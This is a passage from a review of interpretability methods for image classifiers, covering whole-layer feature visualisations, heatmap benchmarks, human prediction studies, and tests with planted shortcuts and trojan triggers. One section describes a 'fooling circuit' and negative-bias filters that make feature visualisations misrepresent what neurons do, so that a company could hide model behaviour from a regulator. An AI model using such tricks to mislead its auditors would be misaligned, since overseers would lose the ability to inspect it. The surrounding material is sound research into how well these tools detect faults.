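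Pictures made from a weighted sum of the neurons' own images can fail in the same way. For this photograph, the learning images of the three neurons are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2), so weights of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give the sum (1, 2).

In general, let $J(x)$ be the matrix of the derivatives of all the neurons in the layer with respect to the pixels, at the image $x$. A target $t$ pulls the pixels in the direction $J(x)^T t$, which is what backpropagation computes at each step. Two targets $t_1$ and $t_2$ have the same effect on the pixels if

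$$J(x)^T(t_1 - t_2) = 0$$

In the example, the difference between the targets is (1, 1, −1). The first two neurons together raise each pixel by 1 and the third lowers both by 1, so the difference cancels out at the input.

When a layer has more neurons than the image has input values, a whole-layer picture always loses some differences between targets. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, while each convolutional layer in the first four blocks of VGG16 has between 401,408 and 3.2 million neurons. For any image, there are therefore at least 250,880 independent ways to change the target without changing the direction of the next step. The layers in the last block have 100,352 neurons, so this count does not imply any loss there.

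Even when the difference between two targets isn't lost completely, they can push the image in almost the same direction. A layer might have one channel for fur, one for snouts and one for dogs' faces. An optimised picture of a furry snout would look much the same whether the network relied on the channel for faces or on the other two. One can check how likely this is before drawing anything by backpropagating both targets and measuring the cosine similarity of the results.

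In a nonlinear layer, $J(x)$ changes as the image changes, so the two targets must change the image in the same way at every step to give the same picture. Suppose each of the three neurons has a ReLU and the optimisation starts from (2, −1). (Pixel values can be negative because software usually subtracts the average colour first.) The second neuron is inactive, so the target (1, 1, 0) raises only $a$ and leaves $b$ at −1, while the target (0, 0, 1) raises both. If the optimisation starts from (1, 1), where all three neurons are active, the two pictures are again identical. A nonlinear layer can also hide differences that a linear one would show. From (−1, −1), no neuron is active, so no target has any effect.

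Hamblin and colleagues checked their attribution inversions by feeding them back into the network and measuring whether they excited or inhibited the chosen neuron. This check would not catch the failure in the example, because the picture (1, 1) raises the class score of both U and V and so passes for each network without distinguishing them.

### Averages and start images

Averaging over positions can remove a difference between two networks before the optimisation begins. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and a fur channel scores 4 on the left and 0 on the right in one network, but 0 and 4 in the other. The average is 2 in both, so a picture made from it cannot show that the networks rely on different dogs.

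An average over photographs hides whether a network uses its features together or separately. One network might have scores of (4, 0) for fur and collars on half of the photographs and (0, 4) on the rest, while another has (2, 2) on every photograph. Both averages are (2, 2). If the read-out is linear, removing the fur channel reduces the first network's class score to zero on half of the photographs and doesn't affect the others, but it halves the second network's score on every photograph.

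Conversely, the start image alone can make two pictures differ. In the ReLU example, the target (1, 1, 0) gives two bright pixels from one start image and one bright pixel from another. A reader who saw both pictures might wrongly conclude that the scores had changed.

This matters most when the optimisation starts from a photograph instead of noise, because the photograph's content is there from the start and only the changes are evidence about the layer. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* makes its caricatures this way, with the photograph's own activations as the target. For a photograph of a red fox, one early layer exaggerated long, straight structures, a later one exaggerated round shapes, and a still later one exaggerated the fox's head.

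*Feature Accentuation* (2024) also starts from the photograph under investigation and notes that different photographs give very different results even for the same neuron. The method can penalise distance from the original photograph. A strong penalty keeps the result close to the original, so two networks that rely on different features could produce nearly the same picture.

Fong and colleagues invert both the full and the masked activations, and take the differences between the resulting pictures to show what the selected channels encode. This is safe only if the same differences appear from several start images. A fair comparison uses the same set of start images for both activations, and requires that pictures of different activations differ more than repeated pictures of the same activations.

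### Grids in which some pixels cannot matter

To judge whether an explanation is correct, one needs a network in which part of the right answer is certain. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, build such networks for testing heatmaps. They arrange four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and compute attribution scores for the class of one of them. The localisation score is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the right photograph:

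$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution inside the photograph}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25.

In the usual version of this test, the whole grid passes through the network, so features of one dog can raise the score for another breed in a different corner. A heatmap that highlights both dogs may therefore be correct. Rao and colleagues remove this ambiguity in a version called DiFull, which passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier. The other three photographs cannot influence the chosen output, so any attribution to them is an error.

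They produced 2,000 heatmaps per method in each setting, mainly for VGG19 and ResNet-152, using photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. For DiFull, they put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, but only one could affect the output. Gradient times input and integrated gradients located that photograph almost perfectly, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted both. Equal credit for both photographs would give a localisation score of 0.5. Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions, so a channel that matters in one corner gets the same weight in the other. Layer-CAM, a variant that does not average the gradients, avoided the problem.

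Rao and colleagues also compare methods at the same layer. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and gradient times input to the pixels, so a difference between the heatmaps may come from the layer rather than the method. In the ordinary grid test, gradient times input and integrated gradients at the pixels placed positive attribution outside the right photograph nearly as often as inside it. At the final convolutional layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM.

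Smoothing also narrowed the gap between methods. On VGG19, heavily smoothed pixel maps from integrated gradients located the photograph better than Grad-CAM did, and the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores rose from 0.3 to 0.78. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, an earlier version of the study, reported a rise from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG11. Smoothing did not systematically improve gradient times input in networks with batch normalisation.

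Relevance propagation scored well at every layer when its rules strongly favoured positive contributions, but poorly at the pixels when its rules treated both signs almost equally. Rao and colleagues suspect that the successful rules mainly carry the signs from the final layer down to the pixels. They also show that rewriting a network without changing its outputs can make these rules assign high relevance to pixels that have no influence.

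They then sort the heatmaps by localisation score, divide them into six groups, with small groups for the best and worst cases, and average each group separately. The group averages showed that RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image, worked well for around half of the grids and gave noisy maps for the rest, a split that a single average would have hidden.

Rao and colleagues call good localisation in DiFull necessary but not sufficient, because the correct attribution within each photograph is unknown. If networks P and Q were part of a DiFull grid, both could score perfectly with the same heatmap.

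The design could still serve as a first check on whole-layer pictures. A target made from the activations would contain all four photographs whatever the class. A target made from gradient times activation would be zero for the three photographs without influence, so their contents should fade from the picture. Like the original test, this would check only location.

### Planted shortcuts and trojans

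Other researchers give a network a known fault and test whether an explanation reveals it. The network still works, unlike one whose weights have been randomised. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays. In some training sets, every image from one age group carried a hospital tag, so a network could learn to identify that group by the tag instead of the bones.

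They confirmed what each network had learned by adding the tag to images that the network had assigned to other groups. They counted it as a shortcut network if this moved more than 85 per cent of the images to the tagged group. For a normal network, the share had to be below 10 per cent for every planted signal and class. They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high.

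| Heatmaps compared | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut and normal networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

With plain and integrated gradients, the two networks' heatmaps were more alike on tagged images than on untagged ones, although only one network relied on the tag. The normal network's heatmaps also resembled the ideal map of the tag, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. A bright tag in a heatmap is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on the tag. The methods did even worse when the planted signal was a blurred background.

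Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images do not reveal the shortcut. The gradient maps differed between the networks on these images, but a difference alone does not indicate a tag, and two normal networks trained separately might differ as much. In a study with 200 participants, people who did not know what to look for could not conclusively reject the shortcut networks using any of the explanations tested.

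Optimised pictures can be made without a photograph that contains the planted signal. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. The triggers were patches, such as a smiley face; styles, such as wood grain; and ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could cause a photograph to be labelled "cicada". The patches and styles changed the label in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, and the objects in 31 to 43 per cent.

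Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a patch, and most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did. They then tested nine methods that generate pictures without access to the triggers. Ten groups of 100 people saw the pictures from either one method or all nine, and each person tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time, and no single method led people to the right answer in more than half of the cases overall.

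None of the nine methods combined a layer's attribution scores into one picture, but two drew single neurons from the penultimate layer. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in turn, found the ten that raised the trojan's target class most on average, and optimised a picture for each. These pictures helped people less than pictures of the class's own output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates several neurons together, and that pictures of single neurons contain many distracting features.

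This result favours combinations over single neurons, but to be useful, a whole-layer picture would have to reveal something that a picture of the output neuron does not. The output neuron already combines the penultimate layer using the network's own weights, and one can draw it without computing attribution scores. A whole-layer picture also depends on a photograph. If the trigger is absent from the photograph and its neurons are inactive, gradient times activation gives them scores of zero, and the target contains no trace of the trigger.

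*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used the network from Casper and colleagues' study. The network contained four further trojans with secret triggers, which entrants could use any method to find. The organisers later revealed that the triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Finding a secret trigger is closer to finding a real fault than choosing from eight listed options is, but the organisers regard even this kind of test as a basic sanity check, because not all faults resemble trojans.

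*Auditing Visualizations* (2022), by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt, comes closest to testing a whole-layer picture. They test whether explanations can reveal abnormal behaviour, such as a trojan. The explanations include heatmaps and caricatures, which combine all the neurons of a layer. They report that existing methods can detect stark abnormalities, such as an unusual reliance on shape, but have difficulty detecting subtler ones. The methods also generally fail to identify which images cause the abnormal behaviour. But the caricatures are based on activations, which do not show what the network uses for its decision.

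Nobody seems to have published a test that plants a known mechanism in a network and checks whether a whole-layer picture made from attribution scores reveals it. Melander and colleagues removed channels to test their choice of channels, but they did not test whether a picture would have led a reader to the same conclusion.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test would use pairs of networks whose heatmaps match but whose mechanisms are known to differ. For example, researchers could train a network on photographs with small patches, some striped and some red, until its convolutional layers respond to both features. They would then freeze those layers and train two classifiers on top. Stripes would determine the label in one training set and red would determine it in the other, with the remaining feature occurring at random in each.

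The test photographs would contain a patch that is both striped and red. Both networks should rely on this patch, one for its stripes and the other for its colour. To confirm this, the researchers would add patches that are only striped or only red to other photographs. Using the thresholds of Adebayo and colleagues, they could require that stripes alone change the label more than 85 per cent of the time in one network and less than 10 per cent in the other, and the reverse for red. They would also remove channels to check that the networks depend on different ones. The test would use only photographs whose layer heatmaps are nearly identical for the two networks.

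Because the two networks share their convolutional layers, each channel means the same thing in both, so the researchers can compare the lists of scores directly. Any picture based on activations must also be identical for the two networks if the start image and settings are the same, which provides a check on the software. A second set of pairs, trained separately from different random weights, would show whether the results hold more widely. The channels of those networks would not correspond, but the researchers could still compare their pictures.

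For each network, the researchers would make an attribution inversion, a picture added up from the neurons, separate heatmaps for the most important channels, and an optimised picture of the output neuron. Every method that explains a hidden layer would be applied to the same layer, as Rao and colleagues recommend. The optimised pictures would share an image prior and several starting images. As a control, the researchers would include pairs of networks that use the same feature but whose classifiers started from different random weights.

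One program would try to identify the mechanism from the lists of scores, and another from the pictures. People who did not know which network was which would then decide whether each picture indicated stripes or red. All the tests would use networks that had not been used to develop the programs. The sample size would be the number of network pairs, because pictures from the same network are not independent.

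If the mechanism could be identified from the scores but not from the pictures, the problem would be in turning the scores into an image. If it could not be identified from the scores either, the problem would be in the attribution method. Large differences between the control networks would mean that random variation in training can change the pictures. If people recognised the mechanism more often from attribution inversions than from channel heatmaps or pictures of the output neuron, that would be good evidence for whole-layer pictures.

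The experiment could also test the explanation from the three-neuron example. For every pair, the researchers would backpropagate both targets to the pixels and measure the angle between the results. If the explanation is right, pictures should be harder to tell apart when the angle is smaller, even among pairs whose lists of scores differ by the same amount.

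## How far the pictures can be trusted, and what people learn from them

An optimised picture depends on the network, the objective and the image prior, and the picture does not show which of them produced a given detail. Even a picture that reflects the network faithfully has little value if it does not help people predict the network's behaviour. Researchers have tested both points, mostly with pictures of single neurons or channels.

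### Pictures unrelated to what a neuron does

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered networks so that their feature visualisations had nothing to do with how the networks processed photographs. They added a "fooling circuit" to GoogLeNet (Inception-V1). Feature visualisation starts from random noise and ends with an artificial-looking image, so a small classifier can tell its images from photographs at every step. The circuit uses this classifier to switch between one response for photographs and another for visualisation images.

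Suppose neuron $F$ responds to feathers and neuron $D$ to doughnuts. The classifier's output $E$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant $k$, the circuit computes

$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad A = B + C$$

If $k = 100$, $D = 2$ and $F = 5$, then for a photograph $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 5, so $A$ copies the feather neuron. For a synthetic image, $B$ is 2 and $C$ is 0, so $A$ copies the doughnut neuron. A feature visualisation of $A$ therefore shows a doughnut, even though $A$ responds only to feathers when the input is a photograph.

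Geirhos and colleagues did this for every neuron in the last layer, giving each one the picture of another class. In a variant, the pictures showed the Mona Lisa. GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, because the small classifier was wrong about just one image in 200.

Another trick does not need the classifier. Feature visualisation usually drives activations far above the values that photographs produce. Geirhos and colleagues added extra filters to one layer of a ResNet-50, with a bias so negative that no photograph activated them. If photographs never raise a filter's response above 10, for example, a bias of −10 keeps its output at 0, but a synthetic image with a response of 50 gives an output of 40. The extra filters then dominated the optimisation, and all 512 channels in the layer had almost the same picture, although the network's accuracy did not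 change.

Both tricks require control over the network. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a company that hides part of its model's behaviour from a regulator who relies on feature visualisations, though they do not know whether this could become realistic. The tricks show that a picture can misrepresent a neuron's behaviour, but not that this happens in ordinary networks.

### Whether pictures and photographs take the same path

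For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues propose a different test. If a picture of the "cat" neuron explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the rank correlation between activations in each layer of an unaltered GoogLeNet for three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and a photograph and a feature visualisation of the same class ($s_{\text{vis}}$). They then rescaled the result:

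$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

The value is 1 if the picture resembles a photograph of its class as closely as another photograph of that class does, and 0 if it resembles it only as closely as a photograph of something else does. For example, if the correlation with the photograph were 0.5 for another photograph of the class, 0.3 for a photograph of something else and 0.32 for the picture, the value would be 0.1.

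In the first two thirds of the layers, the value was close to 0, meaning that a picture of a cat produced activations about as similar to those for a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza did. The value rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a picture may differ from photographs in its simplest features, but the low values extended to layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

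That conclusion may be too strong. A picture that isolates one feature, such as a cat's whiskers, should activate fewer of the neurons that respond to the rest of a cat, which would lower the correlation. But a picture that activates mostly unrelated neurons would also have a low correlation, so a reader needs other evidence before trusting a picture with a low value. Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing the test would not be enough either, because similar activations in a late layer can come from different paths.

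### What the maximum of a function reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what a feature visualisation could reveal in the best case. They treat a neuron as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1, and assume that the optimisation finds the images with the highest and lowest values exactly. The viewer sees both images, knows both values, and tries to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

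The viewer can always guess the midpoint between the maximum and minimum of $f$, which is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the pictures guarantees a smaller error if the viewer knows only that $f$ is a neural network, even a trained one. For any such network, there is another with the same pictures for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image $x$. The viewer cannot even be sure whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

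A simple example has two pixels between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

Both functions are highest when both pixels are 1 and lowest when both are 0, so they have the same pictures and the same extreme values. But for the image (1, 0), $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. So when a function has more than one input, the viewer can't work out its other values from the pictures, even knowing that it is linear. The viewer can do so if the function is known to be constant, or linear with a single input. If the viewer knows that a function changes slowly enough, the pictures can at least show whether its value for an image is closer to the highest or the lowest.

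These worst-case results prove that a misleading twin exists for every network, but not that training tends to produce one. Real users also look at more than two images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining feature visualisations with other evidence, such as photographs that activate the neuron, and using the visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

### What applies to whole-layer pictures

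Nobody seems to have tried these attacks or tests on a whole-layer picture, but some consequences follow from the way the optimisation works. Suppose the layer contains the deceptive neuron $A$, and an attribution method gives $A$ a high score for a photograph of a bird because of the feathers. The optimisation then starts from noise, which flips the switch, so the gradient of $A$ comes from the doughnut neuron. The picture would show a doughnut even though the score came from feathers. Starting from the photograph could prevent this for as long as the classifier still classifies the changing image as a photograph.

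The extra filters in the ResNet-50 would probably affect only some whole-layer pictures. An objective based on the dot product rewards very large activations, which would activate these filters. Matching a photograph's activations exactly should leave the filters inactive, because the target values came from a photograph.

The same-path test is easier to apply to a whole-layer picture because the picture comes from a known photograph, so one could compare the activations the two produce in every layer below the target. Hamblin and colleagues confirmed that their attribution inversions raised or lowered the chosen neuron's value, but this does not show that the lower layers responded to the picture in the same way as to the photograph.

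The theory also covers whole-layer pictures made by maximising the dot product $\Phi(x)\cdot t$ for a fixed target $t$, because this product is a single number computed from the image, just like a neuron's activation. Such a picture therefore cannot guarantee a good prediction of how well another photograph would match the target. The theory does not establish how often these predictions would succeed in practice.

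Pictures made by adding up the neurons' own images avoid the image prior problem because they come directly from the photograph. The fooling circuit should not affect them if the classifier's output stays constant for small changes to the photograph. They still have the other weaknesses of gradient times input.

### VITAL: matching the statistics of photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) address these doubts by looking for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximising activations. Their references are 50 photographs of the class for a class neuron, and 50 small photo patches that activate it strongly for a hidden neuron or channel.

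The comparison ignores positions. Suppose a channel has the values 0, 1 and 5 at three positions in a reference photograph, and the values 3, 0 and 2 in the new image. VITAL assigns the largest reference value to the position with the largest new value, and so on, which gives the targets 5, 0 and 1. The mean squared error is then

$$\frac{(3-5)^2 + (0-0)^2 + (2-1)^2}{3} = \frac{5}{3}$$

With several references, VITAL first averages their sorted values. Backpropagation then adjusts the pixels to reduce the error over all channels in several layers. An image with twenty eyes would have too many high values in an eye channel, so the method discourages the repeated patterns that are common in feature visualisations. But it ignores positions, so it can also lose the arrangement of parts. Görgün and colleagues show a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure as one of the method's failures.

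Matching activations alone would also reproduce irrelevant features. If most photographs of birds show grass, a picture of a beak neuron would contain grass. For hidden neurons, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation from the chosen neuron. As in attribution inversion, the target then depends on how much the earlier neurons contributed. But VITAL averages over many patches and discards positions, so it describes a neuron in general rather than the network's response to one photograph.

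Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three other methods. The Fourier method describes the image as a sum of waves. MACO does the same but fixes the strength of the waves to that of a typical photograph. DeepInversion uses feature statistics, as VITAL does, but cannot draw hidden neurons. The table shows how often the network under study (ResNet-50) and a separate network (CLIP) assigned the pictures to the intended class.

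| Pictures of class neurons | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures almost as often as photographs. This is evidence that the pictures are readable, but not that they show what ResNet-50 uses. Another measure compares the pictures with photographs using the statistics of their features in ResNet-50's penultimate layer. DeepInversion scored best at 35.8 (lower is better), followed by VITAL at 58.8 and MACO far behind at 360.7. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is close to what VITAL optimises.

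The supplement to *VITAL* compares how strongly 90 hidden neurons respond to the generated pictures and to the 50 photographs that activate them most. An area under the curve of 0.5 means that pictures and photographs activate a neuron about equally. VITAL reached 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The older methods' pictures therefore activated these neurons less than the photographs did, whereas Geirhos and colleagues relied on feature visualisations producing much larger activations. The difference may come from the layers or settings, but it suggests that their trick with the extra filters would not work everywhere.

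### What the reference images contribute

VITAL's pictures depend on the reference photographs as well as on the network. In an experiment in the supplement to *VITAL*, Görgün and colleagues mixed photographs from other classes into each class's references. With 20 such photographs, CLIP recognised 47.3 per cent of the pictures, down from 66.6 per cent. ResNet-50 still recognised 99.9 per cent, so its answers did not reveal the loss of quality. That loss came entirely from the references, because the network and its class neurons had not changed.

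A readable picture can include parts that are irrelevant to the network's decision. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, VITAL drew the whole mushroom when it did not use relevance scores, but only the cap and the colour of the spore print when it did, which suggests that the network did not use the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. Their main results for class neurons come from pictures made without relevance scores, so some of the detail that makes those pictures easy to recognise may not have affected the classification.

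### DiG-IN: a diffusion model as the prior

A stronger prior gives more realistic images. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise and a text prompt into an image by removing the noise step by step. In the version used, the starting noise and the numbers that encode the text completely determine the image. The method can therefore backpropagate from a classifier through all the steps and adjust the noise and the text encoding instead of the pixels, so nobody has to find a prompt that describes the result.

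The objective can be the activation of a neuron or, for example, the disagreement between two classifiers about a class $y$:

$$\max_x\; p_f(y\,|\,x) - p_g(y\,|\,x)$$

Augustin and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to resist adversarial changes. Here $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give the class. The resulting images kept the shapes of objects but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The resistant classifier became more confident about the images, while the ordinary one gave the class a probability of zero. This agrees with earlier findings that such training makes networks rely more on shape.

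Augustin and colleagues also compared CLIP, which classifies an image by its similarity to the name of a class, with a classifier trained on ImageNet. The optimised images showed that CLIP mislabelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". They then searched a large collection of real images for similar scenes, and CLIP made the same mistakes. The optimised images had led to a testable prediction, as the activation atlas did with the baseball patch.

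A diffusion model can add details that the network never used. Suppose a neuron's activation depends only on part $s$ of an image and not on the rest, $r$. The optimisation then determines only $s$, so $r$ comes from the prior. A weak prior may leave $r$ as noise, which a viewer can ignore, but a diffusion model fills it with whatever usually accompanies $s$. For example, earlier researchers had linked one neuron to the class "fiddler crab", and the images from DiG-IN associated it with sand. If such an image also showed the sea, a viewer could not tell whether the neuron responded to the sea or Stable Diffusion had added it because sand and sea often occur together.

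Görgün and colleagues raise the same objection to generative priors, but VITAL's reference photographs can also introduce things that merely tend to occur together. Removing a detail and measuring the activation again would show whether that detail contributes to it. The search for real images tested whole scenes in a similar way, but not each object in them.

A diffusion model can also leave out features that a network responds to. Augustin and colleagues note that their method can find a problem only if the diffusion model can generate an image of it. If a network responds to a fine pattern that looks like noise, the diffusion model may replace it with a more natural feature that activates the same neuron less strongly.

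### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether pictures help people to predict a network's activations. Participants saw nine reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet. They then saw two copies of a new photograph, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square over a different part, and chose the copy they thought activated the channel more strongly. The researchers had placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it did so least.

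Five groups of 50 Mechanical Turk participants took part, and each group saw different reference images. Each participant answered 18 main questions. The two lead authors also answered all the questions as experts. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Reference images | Mechanical Turk participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the channel | 67% | 73% |
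| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All the reference images helped a little, but feature visualisations helped no more than ordinary photographs. This counts against the claim that an optimised picture isolates the cause of an activation while photographs show only what tends to occur with it. The experts' results make it unlikely that the other participants misunderstood the task.

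People without reference images did better than chance because some answers are easy to guess. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible was correct 63 per cent of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered an area with less contrast. People who saw the pictures therefore did only about four percentage points better than the best simple rules.

Accuracy varied widely between channels. One channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black was easy, but for most channels accuracy was close to chance or just above it. People also tended to do better when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that squares of a fixed size cannot cover a feature precisely, so other interventions might give different results.

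*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports using the same task to test MACO, a newer way of making the pictures, with 174 participants. Both the type of picture and the network significantly predicted how often people chose correctly. The paper suggests repeating the test with directions instead of single neurons.

The supplement to *VITAL* describes a test with 42 participants and nine hidden neurons of a ResNet-50. People chose correctly in 95.2 per cent of cases with VITAL (120 of 126), 88.9 per cent with MACO (112 of 126) and 87.3 per cent with the Fourier method (110 of 126). VITAL's lead over MACO is therefore only eight answers. The questions were probably easier than those of 2021, when people using a similar Fourier method chose correctly in only 67 per cent of cases. The published results include no group that answered without pictures, so they do not show how much any of the pictures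 helped.

### Predicting a classifier from heatmaps

Studies of heatmaps have also moved from measuring preference, as the ophthalmologists' study did, to measuring how well people can predict a classifier's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, trained 1,150 participants to do this. Participants first saw photographs with the classifier's answers and heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new photographs, which were shown without heatmaps because these might give the answers away.

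The score, called utility, compares their accuracy with that of people who trained without heatmaps. A score of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. In the last session of one task, accuracy was 84.1 per cent for people trained with Grad-CAM and 62.9 per cent for people trained without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.34. The table shows the overall scores for three tasks, each with a different classifier. One classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, another identified leaves that are difficult for non-experts, and the third had misclassified half of the ImageNet photographs in its task.

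| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The control was a map of the areas that naturally attract a viewer's attention. Heatmaps helped most with wolves and huskies, where it was enough to notice that the classifier used the snow or grass. None of the heatmaps helped on ImageNet. Knowing which part of the image the classifier used may not have been enough there, since a classifier can respond to the right object but use the wrong feature of it.

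Automatic measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people. Colin and colleagues had more success with measures of how complex a heatmap was and how hard its highlighted features were to identify. They call for explanations that provide a different kind of information. Whole-layer pictures would be one candidate, but the study does not show that they would do better.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people recognise a classifier's mistakes. Nearly 1,000 participants saw explanations from four methods, including Grad-CAM and two methods that compare parts of a photograph with examples from the training set. When participants saw one prediction at a time, they found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

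In a harder task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation but no class name, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues give 40 per cent as an example of their accuracy, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Participants still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. People can therefore value an explanation highly even when it does little to help them notice mistakes.

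### Locating and describing a feature

Even a prediction task can make pictures seem more useful than they are. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, examined a common task in which people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly. They then choose which of two new images activates the unit more. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out one answer using only the weakly activating images.

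In an earlier comparison, people scored 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer, but the transformer did better relative to the new baselines.

Colin and colleagues therefore used tasks that had no wrong option to eliminate. Participants saw a MACO picture of a feature, nine photographs that activated it and a heatmap for each photograph. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The features were directions from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, and the analysis included 377 participants. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median click score ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks. People can thus learn to locate many features, but the study does not separate how much the optimised picture helped from how much the photographs and heatmaps did.

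Confidence was a poor guide here too, as people were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, the network with the lowest click score. Features confined to a small area were easier to understand. Networks with more confined features had higher click scores (a correlation of 0.91), though only six networks were compared. If the same applies to whole-layer pictures, those that combine features from all over a photograph may be especially hard to read.

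Two papers from 2026 also used prediction tasks. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) had 21 people work out what two features responded to and predict how strongly each would activate. This took 25 minutes on average for only two features, so testing a whole layer one feature at a time would be very slow.

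*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies how correct its explanations are. Participants predict how a simulated AI will classify a graph, using heatmaps that overlap by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent with the part that determines the answer. A similar design could measure how much invented details in an optimised picture mislead people.

None of these studies tested a whole-layer picture, and there seems to be no published study that did. Zimmermann and colleagues' task could be adapted with little change, so that people see the whole-layer picture for a photograph and predict which of two patches would lower the class score more if covered. People could already answer that from a heatmap, so a more informative version would have them compare two edits at the same place, such as removing a dog's collar and changing the colour of its fur. The comparison groups would see no picture,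 a heatmap, or the whole-layer picture for a different photograph. If the picture for a different photograph helped just as much, the benefit would not come from what the network computed for the photograph being tested.
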